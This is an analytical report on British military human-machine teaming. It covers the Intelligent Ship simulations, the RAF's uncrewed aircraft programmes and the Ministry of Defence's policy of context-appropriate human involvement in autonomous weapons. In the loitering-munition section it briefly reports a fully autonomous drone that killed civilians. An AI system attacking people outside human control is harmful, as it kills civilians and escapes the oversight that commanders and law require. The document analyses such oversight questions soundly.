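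| Decision | Officers | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the route | Commanding officer | KNOT (turns written orders into data), GALILEO (splits the mission into tasks), AFPO (tests alternative plans), TacNav (navigation), ACE (engines and power) |
| Change the route on the way | Officer of the watch | TacNav, AFPO, ACE, SYCOIEA (assesses threats and proposes responses), IRIS (display) |
| Fight off a threat | Air warfare officer, principal warfare officer | SYCOIEA, TacNav, Red Mirror (predicts the enemy's next move) |
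| Deal with fire, flood and other damage | Principal warfare officer, marine engineering officer | IBIS (puts repairs in order), SYCOIEA, TacNav, ACE |

The Intelligent Ship Artificial Intelligence Network (ISAIN) connected the programs. A program that needed a route sent its request to ISAIN, which passed it to whichever program could supply the route. Engineers could therefore replace one navigation program with another without rewriting the rest. ISAIN could also hold back a program's output until a person approved it.

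In an air attack, a recommendation would travel roughly as follows:

1. The simulated sensors report an object in the air, and ISAIN corrects or fills in faulty data before passing it on.
2. SYCOIEA judges whether the object is a threat and proposes a response.
3. TacNav looks for a heading that suits the weapon and avoids a collision.
4. If the two proposals conflict, another program, CIAO, ranks them.
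5. An officer sees the result on a display and accepts or vetoes it, depending on how much automation the team has chosen.

Without the network, each officer reads the screens of one to three programs and tells colleagues what they need to know.

### Phases 1 and 2

DASA offered £1 million in phase 1, with up to £100,000 for each six-month project. In January 2020, DASA reported in *Revolutionary Artificial Intelligence warship contracts announced* that nine projects shared the money. Separately, the IT company CGI built the first version of ISAIN and began work on TacNav, while the engineering consultancy BMT studied how more AI would affect ship design. DASA told bidders not to let security, assurance or fallback modes constrain their ideas at first. That is reasonable for early research, but Dstl had still not considered security or safety approval in detail when phase 2 ended.

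Phase 2 had £3 million in funding, with up to £1.5 million for a single integration contract and up to £250,000 for each contract to develop an agent. DASA made the awards in early November 2020, according to Naval Technology. Nine projects again received funding, and Joint Forces News' *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (2021) lists eight recipients, including Rolls-Royce, SeeByte and Nottingham Trent University. Defence Online (2021) reported in April that CGI had won the integration contract. CGI worked with DIEM Analytics, Decision Lab and Thales. The phase finished in March 2022.

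Because DASA chose the agents by competition, Dstl got a broad collection of programs instead of a set designed to work together. Some began as fully automatic systems, and their developers later added screens for human operators. At a briefing for phase 3 bidders, someone asked whether the earlier phases had reached no strong conclusion because the work "was a mess". Dstl answered in *Intelligent Ship Phase 3* (2023) that much of it had been "designed by accident and opportunity".

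### The mission in the Channel

Dstl held four evaluations at Command Lab, its simulated operations room near Portsmouth. The official summary, *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023), describes the scenario. An enemy holds the land on both sides of the English Channel and is harassing merchant ships and turning them back. A British carrier group has to break the blockade, and the Intelligent Ship goes in first to gather information. Officers planned the ship's entry, made the transit, dealt with a submarine and enemy probes, defended against air attack and handled damage.

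A small group of Dstl's military advisers, all experienced officers, filled the five operator roles in the table above. They had little time to learn the programs because integration, debugging, training and testing all had to fit into two weeks for each evaluation. After the second evaluation, the team replaced whole mission phases with scenes of about 30 minutes, which were easier to restart when something broke.

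The final evaluation had five runs, some with the programs networked and some with each program working alone to help its operator. After each scene, the officers rated their workload, their awareness of the situation and their trust in the automation. The project team also recorded screens, conversations and messages between programs.

Dstl decided not to compare the new system with a present-day operations room. The officers had trained for years on existing equipment, while some of the new programs were less than two years old, and a future crew might have different jobs. These are good reasons, but without a comparison the project could not show that the Intelligent Ship was better than the Navy's existing ships.

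### What the officers reported

Networking the programs appeared to make the officers feel less hurried, and perhaps to reduce their mental effort. Both effects were clearest in air defence and damage control, when the pace was fastest. But the officers rated their awareness lower with networked programs during planning, the transit and the enemy probes. They also talked to one another less overall, and trust seemed to fall.

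Tate and colleagues are right to call these effects only "potentially significant". The three questionnaires have 15 scales in total. If networking had no effect and the scales were independent, there would still be about a 54% chance of at least one result being statistically significant at the 5% level. The officers also never swapped roles, so differences between roles may only reflect the individuals who filled them.

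Cooke and Tate also give conflicting accounts of the order of the runs, writing in one place that the stand-alone runs came first and in another that the networked runs did. If the networked runs came first, practice alone may explain why the officers were more aware in the stand-alone runs. If the networked runs came second, practice should have improved awareness in them, so the fall is more worrying, but practice could also explain why the officers felt less rushed.

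The finding on awareness is still plausible because Bainbridge's work would predict it. Officers learn about the situation by assembling a plan from several sources, and they lose that chance when they receive a finished plan. Awareness also fell in the slower parts of the mission, when the officers had less need for the time they saved.

The two accounts differ on trust. Tate and colleagues report that trust in the system fell, whereas Cooke and Tate report that the "propensity to trust" fell. The questionnaire measures propensity with statements such as "Automated systems generally work well", which concern attitudes to automation in general. A few days in a laboratory would be unlikely to change those attitudes much, so the officers may have been thinking of the system they were using.

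Officers also had a practical reason to distrust the system, because many automatic processes gave little sign that they had started. In the first two evaluations, the officers kept asking one another aloud whether the system was doing what they had told it to do. CGI built a dashboard to show what the system was doing, but the servers could not run it alongside the other programs, so the officers did the final evaluation without it. Some of the lost trust may therefore have been a reasonable response to poor information, and a working dashboard might have restored it.

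None of the questionnaire's 19 statements covers whether the software is pursuing what the officer wants. The closest are two about the developers, including "The developers take my well-being seriously", which an officer could agree with even if a program was optimising the wrong thing.

The project also tested how easily an enemy could anticipate the ship. Blue Mirror, a version of Red Mirror applied to the ship itself, predicted its changes of course using only what an opponent could observe. It was right 50% of the time when the prediction had to be accurate to within a 10-degree sector, and 90% of the time for a 40-degree sector. DCDC lists predictability as a reason for trust, but in war it can also help the enemy. Cooke and Tate suspect that the ship was predictable partly because TacNav obeyed the international rules for avoiding collisions, which a captain in battle might ignore.

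The largest gap in the evaluations is that the published results cover how the officers felt, but not whether they made better decisions or stopped more missiles. DASA had wanted to explore whether the whole system would be greater than the sum of its parts. To find out, Dstl would have needed to score how well the mission went with officers alone, programs alone and both together. Cooke and Tate recommend more measures of output in future. They also point out that the programs had received only clean, simulated data.

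### When the engines and the tactics conflict

ACE, the Artificial Chief Engineer, is a Rolls-Royce program that manages a ship's power and propulsion. It takes its priorities from the ship's command, checks the condition of the machinery and works out the best configuration. Officers can ask it to favour low noise, economy or keeping equipment available. Mansor, in *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* (2022), describes three modes:

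- Information Only: ACE carries out its decision and tells the operator.
- Veto Option Available: ACE waits for a set period, then acts unless the operator objects.
- Approval Required: ACE acts only if the operator agrees.

The first mode's name is misleading, because ACE has the most power in that mode. The three modes closely match levels 5, 4 and 3 of the contracts in the Cognitive Cockpit.

The simulated ship was an 8,000-tonne destroyer with one gas turbine, four diesel generators and two electric motors. Suppose it is cruising at 18 knots on the motors and would need the turbine to reach its top speed of 26 knots. The captain has told ACE to keep equipment available, so ACE leaves the turbine off because it has a worn bearing. SYCOIEA then detects an attack, and the best response requires full speed.

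Making either program better at its own job would not settle this. Suppose that starting the turbine to speed up would cut the chance of a missile hit from 10% to 6%, but raise the chance of losing the turbine from 2% to 20%. Speeding up is worth it only if a hit is more than four and a half times as bad as losing the turbine. Somebody has to decide how much worse a hit is, and a captain far from port who expects more attacks might choose a lower ratio than a captain close to home.

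In the design, command makes that choice. If the captain changes the priority from availability to speed, ACE recalculates and starts the turbine. If nobody changes it, the result depends on the priorities already in the software. Phase 2 was weak here because the system had no central record of mission priorities. Cooke and Tate acknowledge that some programs inferred their priorities from the command aim or the state of damage control. Two programs could therefore work from different assumptions about the captain's priorities, even if both were working correctly.

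CIAO was the project's first attempt at arbitration, resolving conflicts between programs in a way that people can follow. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for good results. In phase 2 it arbitrated between SYCOIEA and TacNav. Most other areas had only one program, so there were no rival recommendations to compare.

As with the cockpit contracts, if the marine engineering officer was too busy to answer, the turbine would stay off if ACE needed approval but start if ACE only allowed a veto. During the ISAIN evaluations, ACE ran only in Information Only mode, so the software controlled the machinery on the simulated network by itself.

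Rolls-Royce tried the other two modes separately, and the officers said they either lacked the information to approve or veto ACE's decisions or could not interpret it quickly. They had found much the same screen clear when ACE was acting alone. Mansor had too few participants for statistical significance, but the finding makes sense, because a person who has to authorise a decision needs to know the reasons for it and the alternatives, while someone who is only watching can accept it if it looks sensible.

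### Phase 3

Dstl narrowed the project for phase 3. The competition document, *The Intelligent Ship* (2023), offered £1.7 million to a single consortium to study above-water warfare, with air defence as the suggested focus. Bidders had to design the jobs of people and programs together, and to create harder conflicts for the arbitration software to resolve. By then Dstl had replaced "human-machine teaming" with "human-autonomy teaming" in its project documents. CGI again led the work, which was due to run until the end of 2024, according to Naval News' *UK looks to explore human-autonomy teams for naval C2*.

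*Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (Tate and Cooke, 2024) describes the project's work as of its end. The consortium worked out what air defence requires and built a team structure from that, instead of copying the Navy's ranks and roles. It also searched an example battle for "hot spots", points where a decision is so complex or urgent that it strains the whole team, and assessed how much of each decision to automate.

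Arbitration became a hierarchy in which one arbitrator might choose between two navigation programs, and a higher one would then rank the possible courses of action against limits such as the available power. The consortium considered fixed rules, optimisation, reinforcement learning and Bayesian methods, which update earlier beliefs as data arrive. Fixed rules are the easiest to explain. In the turbine example, a rule might be to accept any risk to the engines when a missile is approaching. The crew could learn that rule quickly, but it would be wrong if the turbine was certain to fail and the missile was likely to miss.

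Tate and Cooke also propose a "HAT manager", a program that would divide tasks between people and software, help the officers stay aware of what the software is doing, and apply ethical and policy limits. This is a sensible response to the problems of phase 2, but it adds one more program for the officers to understand. The paper describes designs and lessons but gives no scores from operators, so it does not establish whether the redesign restored awareness and trust.

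Warships usually keep manual controls for use after a failure or damage. Tate and Cooke warn that this may eventually become impossible, because the systems will be too complex, the controls too expensive or the crew too small. This matters for teaming because the ministry's 2025 concept for command and control relies on people as a backup when technology fails, and they cannot take over on a ship without manual controls.

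### Live missiles off Scotland

In May 2021, while phase 2 was under way, the frigate HMS Lancaster and the destroyer HMS Dragon tested two decision aids, STARTLE and SYCOIEA, against a supersonic missile threat during Formidable Shield, a NATO exercise off the Hebrides. The trial was part of a separate Dstl programme, Above Water Systems, according to the government's press release, *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*.

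STARTLE, from the company Roke, watches the air picture and alerts sailors to possible threats. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) reported that Roke had modelled it on the way mammals learn to fear a danger signal. SYCOIEA recommends which weapon to use, for one ship or a whole force. According to Janes' *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'*, the programs ran on computing equipment that BAE Systems had connected to the ships' combat systems, and Dstl wanted live data to refine them.

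The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) says SYCOIEA helped teams identify missiles and choose weapons faster than the most experienced operator could. Leading Seaman Sean Brooks, who used the software aboard Lancaster, said he could "even outwit the operations room". Neither official account gives times, error rates or the number of false alarms. The trial showed that the software could work with real sensors on a real ship, which Command Lab could not show. It was a weaker test of judgement, because crews on a missile range expect missiles, whereas the harder problem in a crowded sea is to avoid shooting at something harmless.

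### What had come of it by 2026

DASA expected phase 3 to inform Dstl's design guides for human-autonomy teams and the Future Air Dominance System, the Navy's plan for replacing its air defence destroyers. Shephard's *UK Royal Navy shifts focus from warships to system-led warfare* reports that the government began to reveal a revised plan for the fleet in the middle of 2026. Lessons about a team inside one large ship may still apply to a fleet of crewed and uncrewed vessels, but the fleet's programs would have to share information over radio links that an enemy can jam.

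Dstl continued related work in late 2025, when its analysts spent three months studying sensing, communications and decision-making across the future force, according to *How Dstl helped develop the hybrid Navy concept*. The Navy is also upgrading the combat management system on its current warships, which already helps operators evaluate threats and assign weapons (ASDNews, *Threat Detection Systems on Royal Navy Warships Upgraded*, 2025). SYCOIEA does the same job, but the upgrade does not necessarily include any of its code.

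The ministry owns ISAIN, and the phase 3 contract required the consortium to install the finished system at Command Lab. Dstl could therefore repeat the comparison between networked and stand-alone programs with more officers, a working dashboard and a count of the missiles that got through.

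## Crewed and uncrewed aircraft as a team

The officers on the Intelligent Ship sat together and could ask one another what the software was doing. A fighter pilot leading uncrewed aircraft must also fly their own, and may be hundreds of miles from the others, connected only by a radio link that the enemy will try to jam. Britain has been working towards teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft since 2015. By late 2026 the Royal Air Force (RAF) had small jamming drones, and an uncrewed fighter was due to fly in 2027.

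### What the pilot and the aircraft tell each other

Commanders can give an uncrewed partner aircraft tasks on which they would prefer not to risk a pilot. It might fly ahead to look for radars, jam them, carry extra missiles or act as a decoy. These aircraft were once usually called "loyal wingmen", but the RAF now considers that term outdated and prefers "autonomous collaborative platform", which covers everything from disposable drones upwards. "Collaborative combat aircraft" usually means the larger ones that resemble fighters.

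The pilot is too busy to steer an uncrewed aircraft as well, so gives it a task. A useful order includes the area to search, what to look for, where the aircraft must not go, how much risk it may run and whether it may use weapons. The pilot also needs to know the uncrewed aircraft's position, fuel and faults, what it has found, how certain the identification is and what it will do next.

The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* of March 2024 asks for aircraft that recognise targets automatically, carry out tasks "without continuous human control" and can operate while disconnected. It sets no procedure for a lost link, and every obvious choice has a drawback. If the aircraft flies home, an enemy with good jamming equipment can send the whole force home. If it circles and waits, it burns fuel and becomes an easy target. If it carries on, it may act on orders that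 the pilot would have changed. A reasonable compromise would be to keep scouting but hold fire.

The link can also fail without enemy interference. In July 2026 Wes Streeting, the new defence secretary, promised uncrewed fighters that would fly five at a time, "500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots controlling them" (*Defence Secretary Wes Streeting MP, keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit*). Direct radio links of this kind need a roughly straight path, which the curve of the Earth can block. By the standard formula for the radio horizon, an aircraft 500 miles from a Typhoon at 40,000 feet would have to stay above about 24,000 feet to keep the link. If it dived below that to hide from radar or look under cloud, it would need another aircraft or a satellite to relay the signal.

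### Mosquito and the swarm trials

Dstl began its Lightweight Affordable Novel Combat Aircraft (LANCA) work in 2015 to find out whether new methods could drastically reduce the cost and development time of combat aircraft. This led to Project Mosquito, a three-year, £30 million contract for a prototype. According to the UK Government's January 2021 press release, *£30-million injection for UK’s first uncrewed fighter aircraft*, Spirit AeroSystems in Belfast led the industrial team and Dstl was the technical authority. The ministry expected full-scale flight tests by the end of 2023. It hoped the findings would lead, by the end of the decade, to an aircraft that could fly alongside Typhoons and F-35s and shoot down enemy aircraft.

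Mosquito never got past the design phase. The ministry announced its end on 24 June 2022 (Jennings, 2022). The UK Government's *Royal Air Force Rapid Capabilities Office announce review of Project Mosquito* attributed the decision to analysis and experiments by the RAF and Dstl that favoured "smaller, less costly, but still highly capable" aircraft. The procurement minister, Jeremy Quin, said the following month that Mosquito "was not a procurement programme" but a technology demonstration, according to Airforce Technology. That was true, but because the aircraft never flew, the project could not show whether a pilot in combat could manage one.

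The swarm trials got further. In 2019 DASA awarded £2.5 million, its largest single contract until then, to a consortium led by Blue Bear Systems Research. The UK Government's *£2.5-million injection for drone swarms* describes the project, Many Drones Make Light Work, as involving about 20 aircraft. Janes reported that a minister later described the aim as up to 20 small drones "under the control of one individual". In the final two-week demonstration, according to Dstl's account quoted in Janes (2021), three operators managed 20 drones and analysed what their equipment detected, over more than 220 sorties.

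Three people for 20 drones is still a good ratio, but they worked from a mobile control station and had no aircraft of their own to fly. The word "swarm" may also overstate what the technology can do. In July 2026, RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* described current systems as a single operator with multiple platforms, which is less advanced than drones that react collectively to new situations.

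In October 2022 the ministry announced an industry day for a successor to LANCA that would draw on Mosquito and on Project Alvina, another swarm project, according to Jennings (2022).

### The three tiers and StormShroud

The RAF's 2024 strategy sorts uncrewed aircraft by how much their loss would matter, an approach that Neumann (2024), in *UK disposable frontline drones set for 2025 deployment*, traces to the lessons of Mosquito:

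- Tier 1, disposable: lasts for one mission or very few
- Tier 2, attritable: should survive the mission, but the RAF can accept losses
- Tier 3, survivable: so valuable that a loss would change how the RAF fights

The RAF planned to operate disposable aircraft by the end of 2024 and to make attritable ones a critical part of its combat force by 2030. By 2035 it wanted uncrewed aircraft to work seamlessly with its next crewed fighter. The tiers help a commander choose which aircraft to risk, but they do not specify which decisions an aircraft may make without a human. The strategy's foreword leaves the "debate on ethical and legal employment" for later.

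StormShroud was the first aircraft to enter service under the strategy. It combines a small drone, the Tekever AR3, with Leonardo's BriteStorm jammer to jam enemy radars so that Typhoons and F-35s can get past. Quwa's *RAF launches Storm Fighter Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* lists its wingspan as about 3.5 metres and its range as around 100 kilometres. The first purchase was worth £19 million (Breaking Defense, 2025) and covered 24 aircraft (FlightGlobal).

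The RAF declared a minimum deployable capability on 1 April 2025 and announced StormShroud's entry into service on 2 May. The first in-service flight took place a month later at the Spadeadam ranges in Cumbria (Royal Air Force's *StormShroud Takes Flight*). More than a year after the announcement, the UK Government was still promising, in *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces*, to bring StormShroud "into service this year", so the May 2025 milestone evidently did not mean the system was complete.

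216 Squadron, which the Royal Air Force re-formed in 2020 for its swarming drones, commands StormShroud with support from the RAF Regiment. Fighter pilots benefit from StormShroud's jamming but do not command the aircraft, so the teamwork is largely between their unit and 216 Squadron.

The BriteStorm jammer assesses the radars around it and picks the countermeasure itself, according to Shephard's *StormShroud enters service with UK RAF to suppress enemy air defences*. Delegating this choice is sensible because radar signals can change faster than a person can respond. A poor choice could still expose the pilot to a missile, so testers need to know how often the jammer makes one.

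In July 2025 the ministry's procurement organisation, Defence Equipment and Support, began asking companies about a second batch of autonomous collaborative platforms (DE&S's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Tranche 2* (2025)). Defense-Aerospace's *RAF Expands Loyal Wingman Program with New UK ACP Tranche 2 Requirements* values it at £20 million before tax. The requirements include cheap one-way drones, hard-to-detect aircraft, and software that needs less hands-on control but still works under human supervision.

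### Storm Fighter and Tempest

*The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) sets aside £300 million over four years to start developing collaborative combat aircraft. The UK Government expects them to fly far ahead of crewed fighters, extend the range of the fighters' sensors and carry extra missiles. It wants every combat squadron to have uncrewed aircraft in the 2030s. The Aviationist's *The UK’s £298B Defence Investment Plan At A Glance* (2026) also lists £250 million for Project Pantheon, which will develop similar aircraft for the Navy's carriers. The Army plans to have up to 24 armed drones flying with its Apache helicopters by 2030.

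On 16 July 2026, in *Minister for Defence Readiness and Industry Luke Pollard MP keynote speech*, Pollard named the RAF programme Storm Fighter and called the aircraft "both guardian angel and an attack dog". The investment plan had set a 2030 deadline for flying a demonstrator, but on 22 July Streeting brought this forward to 2027 and adopted BAE Systems' Brontanax as the demonstrator. Brontanax is about the size of a Hawk training jet, and BAE had already assembled one, largely with its own money, according to *UK's BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with 'Brontanax'* (Young, 2026).

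BAE is aiming for 70% to 80% of a fighter's capabilities at under 25% of the cost, or about $25 million each. At that price, the £300 million would buy 16 aircraft, with nothing left for development. The cost also affects how freely commanders can risk the aircraft. In 2024 the RAF expected uncrewed aircraft to cost about a tenth as much as crewed ones, and StormShroud is cheap. But four of BAE's aircraft, at a quarter of a fighter's price each, would cost as much as the fighter they protect. Commanders could still justify losing one to save a pilot, but they could not afford to do so routinely.

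Storm Fighter is also a return to the idea of an uncrewed fighter. Four years earlier, in 2022, the RAF and Dstl concluded that smaller aircraft offered better value in the near term, while the ministry continued to study wingman concepts for after 2035. The ministry now wants Storm Fighter in operation by the end of the decade.

The longer-term plan is the Global Combat Air Programme, in which Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a stealth fighter that the British call Tempest. The investment plan provides £8.6 billion for it over four years, nearly 29 times the sum for Storm Fighter. FlightGlobal reports a vision of Tempest as a "quarterback" whose pilot would direct uncrewed partners. The pilot stays because nobody can yet guarantee that AI would cope in battle. Later, designers might replace the cockpit in some aircraft with a tonne of fuel, so that one crewed Tempest could fly with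 three uncrewed ones. They are already allowing for some of this in the design.

Pollard rejected replacing crewed aircraft completely, arguing that Britain, unlike Ukraine, has no land border with Russia and has global responsibilities that require combat jets and deep strikes. This is a good argument for long-range jets, but not for putting pilots in them. The case for pilots rests on what AI cannot yet do and on who should decide to use force. The independently written 2025 Strategic Defence Review had already said that the primacy of crewed aircraft was "being fundamentally challenged", as FlightGlobal reported.

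### A mission with four uncrewed aircraft

Suppose a Typhoon pilot has to open a gap in enemy air defences. Two uncrewed scouts, a jammer and an aircraft armed with missiles fly 100 miles ahead. Before take-off, planners chose the search area and the kinds of target the team may attack.

The pilot tells the scouts to search, and they divide the area between them. One finds a radar on a lorry and sends a picture. The pilot orders the jammer to deal with the radar, and the jammer chooses how. The pilot then studies the picture, judges that the radar is military and that no civilians are near it, and authorises an attack. The armed aircraft needs five minutes to get into position.

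Two minutes later, an enemy missile heads for the Typhoon, and the pilot spends a minute avoiding it. Meanwhile the second scout finds a radar beside an airport, possibly one used by civilian air traffic control, and requests instructions but gets no reply. The enemy then jams the link to the armed aircraft, which still has two minutes to fly. The first scout, whose link still works, shows the lorry driving into a village, and the pilot wants to cancel the attack but cannot.

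The outcome depends on a rule chosen before take-off. If the pilot's approval lasts until the pilot cancels it, the armed aircraft may fire into the village. If approval lapses when the link fails, the village is safe, but the enemy can protect its radars by jamming the link. Planners could let approval expire after a fixed time. A lorry at 30 mph covers half a mile in one minute and two and a half miles in five, so a short limit reduces the danger but leaves less time to reach the target. The armed aircraft could also check the scene again before firing, but then its software would have to determine whether any change mattered.

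The Cognitive Cockpit's designers dealt with a smaller version of this problem through contracts that the pilot agreed to in advance. The RAF's 2024 glossary still has an entry for their "automation pact". Their computer, however, was in the same aircraft as the pilot, who could interrupt it without a radio.

In this mission, people keep the following decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it | Needs a working link? | Needs a free moment in flight? |
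|---|---|---|---|
| Set the search area, permitted targets and lost-link rules | Commander and planners, before take-off | No | No |
| Give an aircraft a new task | Pilot | Yes | Yes |
| Judge whether a radar is military and who is near it | Pilot | Yes | Yes |
| Authorise an attack | Pilot | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel an attack | Pilot | Yes | Yes |
| Risk an aircraft beyond the agreed limits | Pilot | Yes | Yes |
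| Turn the Typhoon back | Pilot | No | Yes |

Only decisions made before take-off are unaffected by both jamming and how busy the pilot is. Four aircraft is within the limit that Dstl and QinetiQ found for one operator in 2016, but a pilot avoiding a missile cannot supervise any. The RAF could give the work to someone else, and in its 2024 strategy it expects "remote mission operators" to command growing numbers of aircraft. A remote operator would have more time to supervise them but might depend on a longer and more fragile communications link.

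### Colleague, subordinate or weapon

A human wingman in a second Typhoon could have seen the lorry enter the village and held fire. The wingman can also question an order, refuse an unlawful one and answer for the result in court. *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), from JAPCC, a NATO centre for air power, comes close to describing uncrewed aircraft as wingmen of this kind when it defines them by their "mission-level autonomy" and ability to team with human crews. "Colleague" is a fair description when the aircraft is dividing up a search or avoiding collisions. An aircraft that was also a colleague in the use of force would decide for itself when to fire, without a person authorising the particular attack. Responsibility would fall on whoever sent it. Before it flew, testers would have to show that its judgement was sound in situations nobody had listed.

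Streeting describes Typhoon pilots "controlling" the uncrewed aircraft, which makes it a subordinate. The pilot, or another officer with a link to it, authorises each attack. This makes testing more manageable, though still a large job. Testers need evidence that the aircraft follows commands, reports accurately, stops when told and stays within its limits when it loses contact. They also have to test the pilot, because approval means little if the pilot has only three seconds to look at the picture.

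A commander using a weapon such as a cruise missile authorises the attack at or before launch. The RAF's glossary excludes cruise missiles from "uncrewed systems", although the same entry allows those systems to be expendable and to carry lethal payloads. This distinction is hard to apply to Storm Fire, a planned one-way attack drone that Quwa reports could fly up to 1,000 miles. If Storm Fire flies to coordinates a person has chosen, it is hard to distinguish from a cruise missile, and testers mainly need to know how accurate and reliable it is. If it looks for its own target, the commander is approving an attack on something nobody has yet identified, so testers also need to find out what it might mistake for a target.

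As ministers describe it, Storm Fighter follows a pilot's direction while its link works. When the link fails, an armed Storm Fighter becomes more like a weapon launched with old instructions. The RAF would therefore need to assure it for flight without the link too, even if a pilot will supervise it on most flights.

The 2024 strategy could make this harder. For high-risk operations, the RAF may "modify, adjust, or dispense with" some of its normal regulatory process, and crews may have to train with some uncrewed aircraft only in simulators. The RAF's reasons are that nobody is on board and that the war in Ukraine has shown the value of speed. These are good reasons to accept more crashes over empty ground, but they do not justify less testing of which targets the aircraft attacks, since a mistake could kill civilians or friendly troops.

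If crews train only in simulators, their first real flight with an uncrewed aircraft could be in combat, and they would have little idea how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. Pilots on that flight would be better off if they could quickly change how much they trust the aircraft. The RAF's glossary, however, uses a dictionary definition of trust as "Firm belief in someone or something."

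## The policy of context-appropriate human involvement

The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". Under British policy, this test determines whether an armed aircraft that loses its communications link may attack on instructions that a person gave some time earlier. The test is still in force, although a parliamentary committee, campaigners and many other governments have asked for something firmer.

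### What the 2022 policy requires

The test covers weapons that do all three things themselves, such as Phalanx in automatic mode. It does not cover a cruise missile flying to coordinates a person chose, because the missile does not select its target.

The ministry allows two kinds of involvement. One is "real-time human supervision", as when a sailor watches Phalanx and can stop it. The other is setting the weapon's "operational parameters", such as where it may fly, for how long and what it may attack. A person can finish setting these before launch, so the policy does not require anyone to be able to stop an attack. The ministry's reason is that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need a system that opens fire before a person could react.

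The Ministry of Defence explained its terms more fully in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024). "Context" includes the purpose of the weapon, its physical and digital surroundings, the likely threats, the risks of its behaviour and the regulations that apply. The list ends with "and so on", so officials can add to it. A fight at sea might justify more autonomy than one in a city.

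"Involvement" covers every point in a weapon's life at which authorised and qualified people use their judgement to influence or limit what it does:

- before use: policy, risk management, testing and training
- during use: choosing targets, setting parameters, monitoring the weapon and coordinating it with other forces
- after use: reports, investigations and software updates

The policy fairly describes how people shape what weapons do. But its idea of human involvement includes an engineer who tested the software two years earlier and an investigator who arrives after the attack. People design, test and launch every weapon, so it is hard to imagine one with no human involvement. Whether a weapon meets the policy therefore depends almost entirely on what "appropriate" means.

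The policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. The Ministry of Defence calls these weapons "fully autonomous" and says, as it did in 2018, that it has none and has no plans for any. The policy allows AI in weapons and does not list any type of weapon or target as prohibited. The government has separately promised to keep human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons.

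The 2022 policy also made human-machine teaming official. In it, the ministry cites its 2018 concept note and calls teaming "our default approach to AI adoption", but leaves out the note's restriction to narrow AI. It gives practical reasons for teaming: better results, better use of resources and easier correction of problems. The rule on weapons also rests on law and ethics. The ministry holds that humans, as "unique moral agents", must always be responsible for how defence uses AI. That reason would still hold if machines outperformed people, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that identifies vehicles better than the commander does.

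### The five ethical principles

The ministry drew up five principles with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, after more than 18 months of consultation. They apply to all defence AI, from office software to weapons:

- Human-centricity: staff must assess the good and bad effects on everyone the system touches, including the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: identifiable people must answer for what the system does, and the means of human control must be clear.
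- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must look for unintended bias and harm, and reduce them.
- Reliability: the system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The principle of responsibility comes closest to giving somebody a veto. The ministry says the designated "duty holder", who is accountable for the risk, should not accept a system unless satisfied that they can exercise enough control for the risks involved. The principle of understanding is more lenient, because the ministry will accept an audit of a machine-learning system's outputs where nobody can fully explain the system.

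### Three standards and one loitering munition

Many states and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". In its strict form, it requires a person to have real control over each use of force. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), treats users' working knowledge of a weapon as a key part of such control and argues that nobody can be properly accountable without it.

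A US Department of Defense directive, reissued in January 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes this wording and its British and NATO counterparts as "siblings". All of them rest on the same law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. They differ in the procedures, training and records they imply.

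The Ministry of Defence also uses the campaigners' phrase, promising "meaningful human control" exercised "through context-appropriate human involvement". But the ministry applies this control across a weapon's whole life, whereas the strict definition requires it for each attack. A minister and a campaigner could therefore both support meaningful human control but disagree about whether a particular weapon has it.

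Suppose a commander releases a loitering munition over 100 square kilometres of farmland. It has no radio link and six hours to find a certain type of missile launcher, and it attacks the first one it recognises. Such weapons already exist. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026.

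The commander has recent photographs showing almost no civilians in the area. These are good evidence for the first few minutes of the mission, but by the fifth hour a nearby town may be evacuating along the farm roads. The risk of a mistake also grows with time. If 200 civilian lorries cross the area in six hours, and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a launcher, there is about an 18% chance of at least one mistake. In a one-hour mission with the same rate of traffic, the chance is about 3%.

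None of the three standards comes with a ruling on this weapon, so the results below are a matter of judgement.

| Version of the mission | UK test | US test | Strict meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty desert, no link | Probably passes | Probably passes | Disputed |
| Farmland with roads, no link | Unclear | Unclear | Fails |
| Farmland, with an operator who must approve each attack | Passes | Passes | Passes if the operator has enough time and information |

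The farmland mission without a link is the hard case. A person has set the area, the time limit and the type of target, which are the kind of parameters the British policy accepts as control. The commander has also exercised judgement, as the Americans require. One official could decide that six hours is too long near a town, while another could approve the mission without contradicting the policy. The mission fails the strict standard because nobody controls the particular attack. Supporters of that standard might disagree with each other about the desert mission, where a commander could know enough at launch to control what follows.

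The law of war settles some of these cases. Like the policy, it sets no specific number of hours, but releasing the munition may be unlawful, even if the policy allows it, when the commander has no sound basis for predicting who will be on the roads in the fifth hour.

The commander can limit the time and place of an attack on launchers, but within those limits the munition will attack whatever its training has led it to classify as a launcher.

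### The House of Lords inquiry

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems, led by the crossbench peer Lord Lisvane. The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December that year. The government aimed to be ambitious, safe and responsible, but "aspiration has not lived up to reality", according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution on AI in autonomous weapons*.

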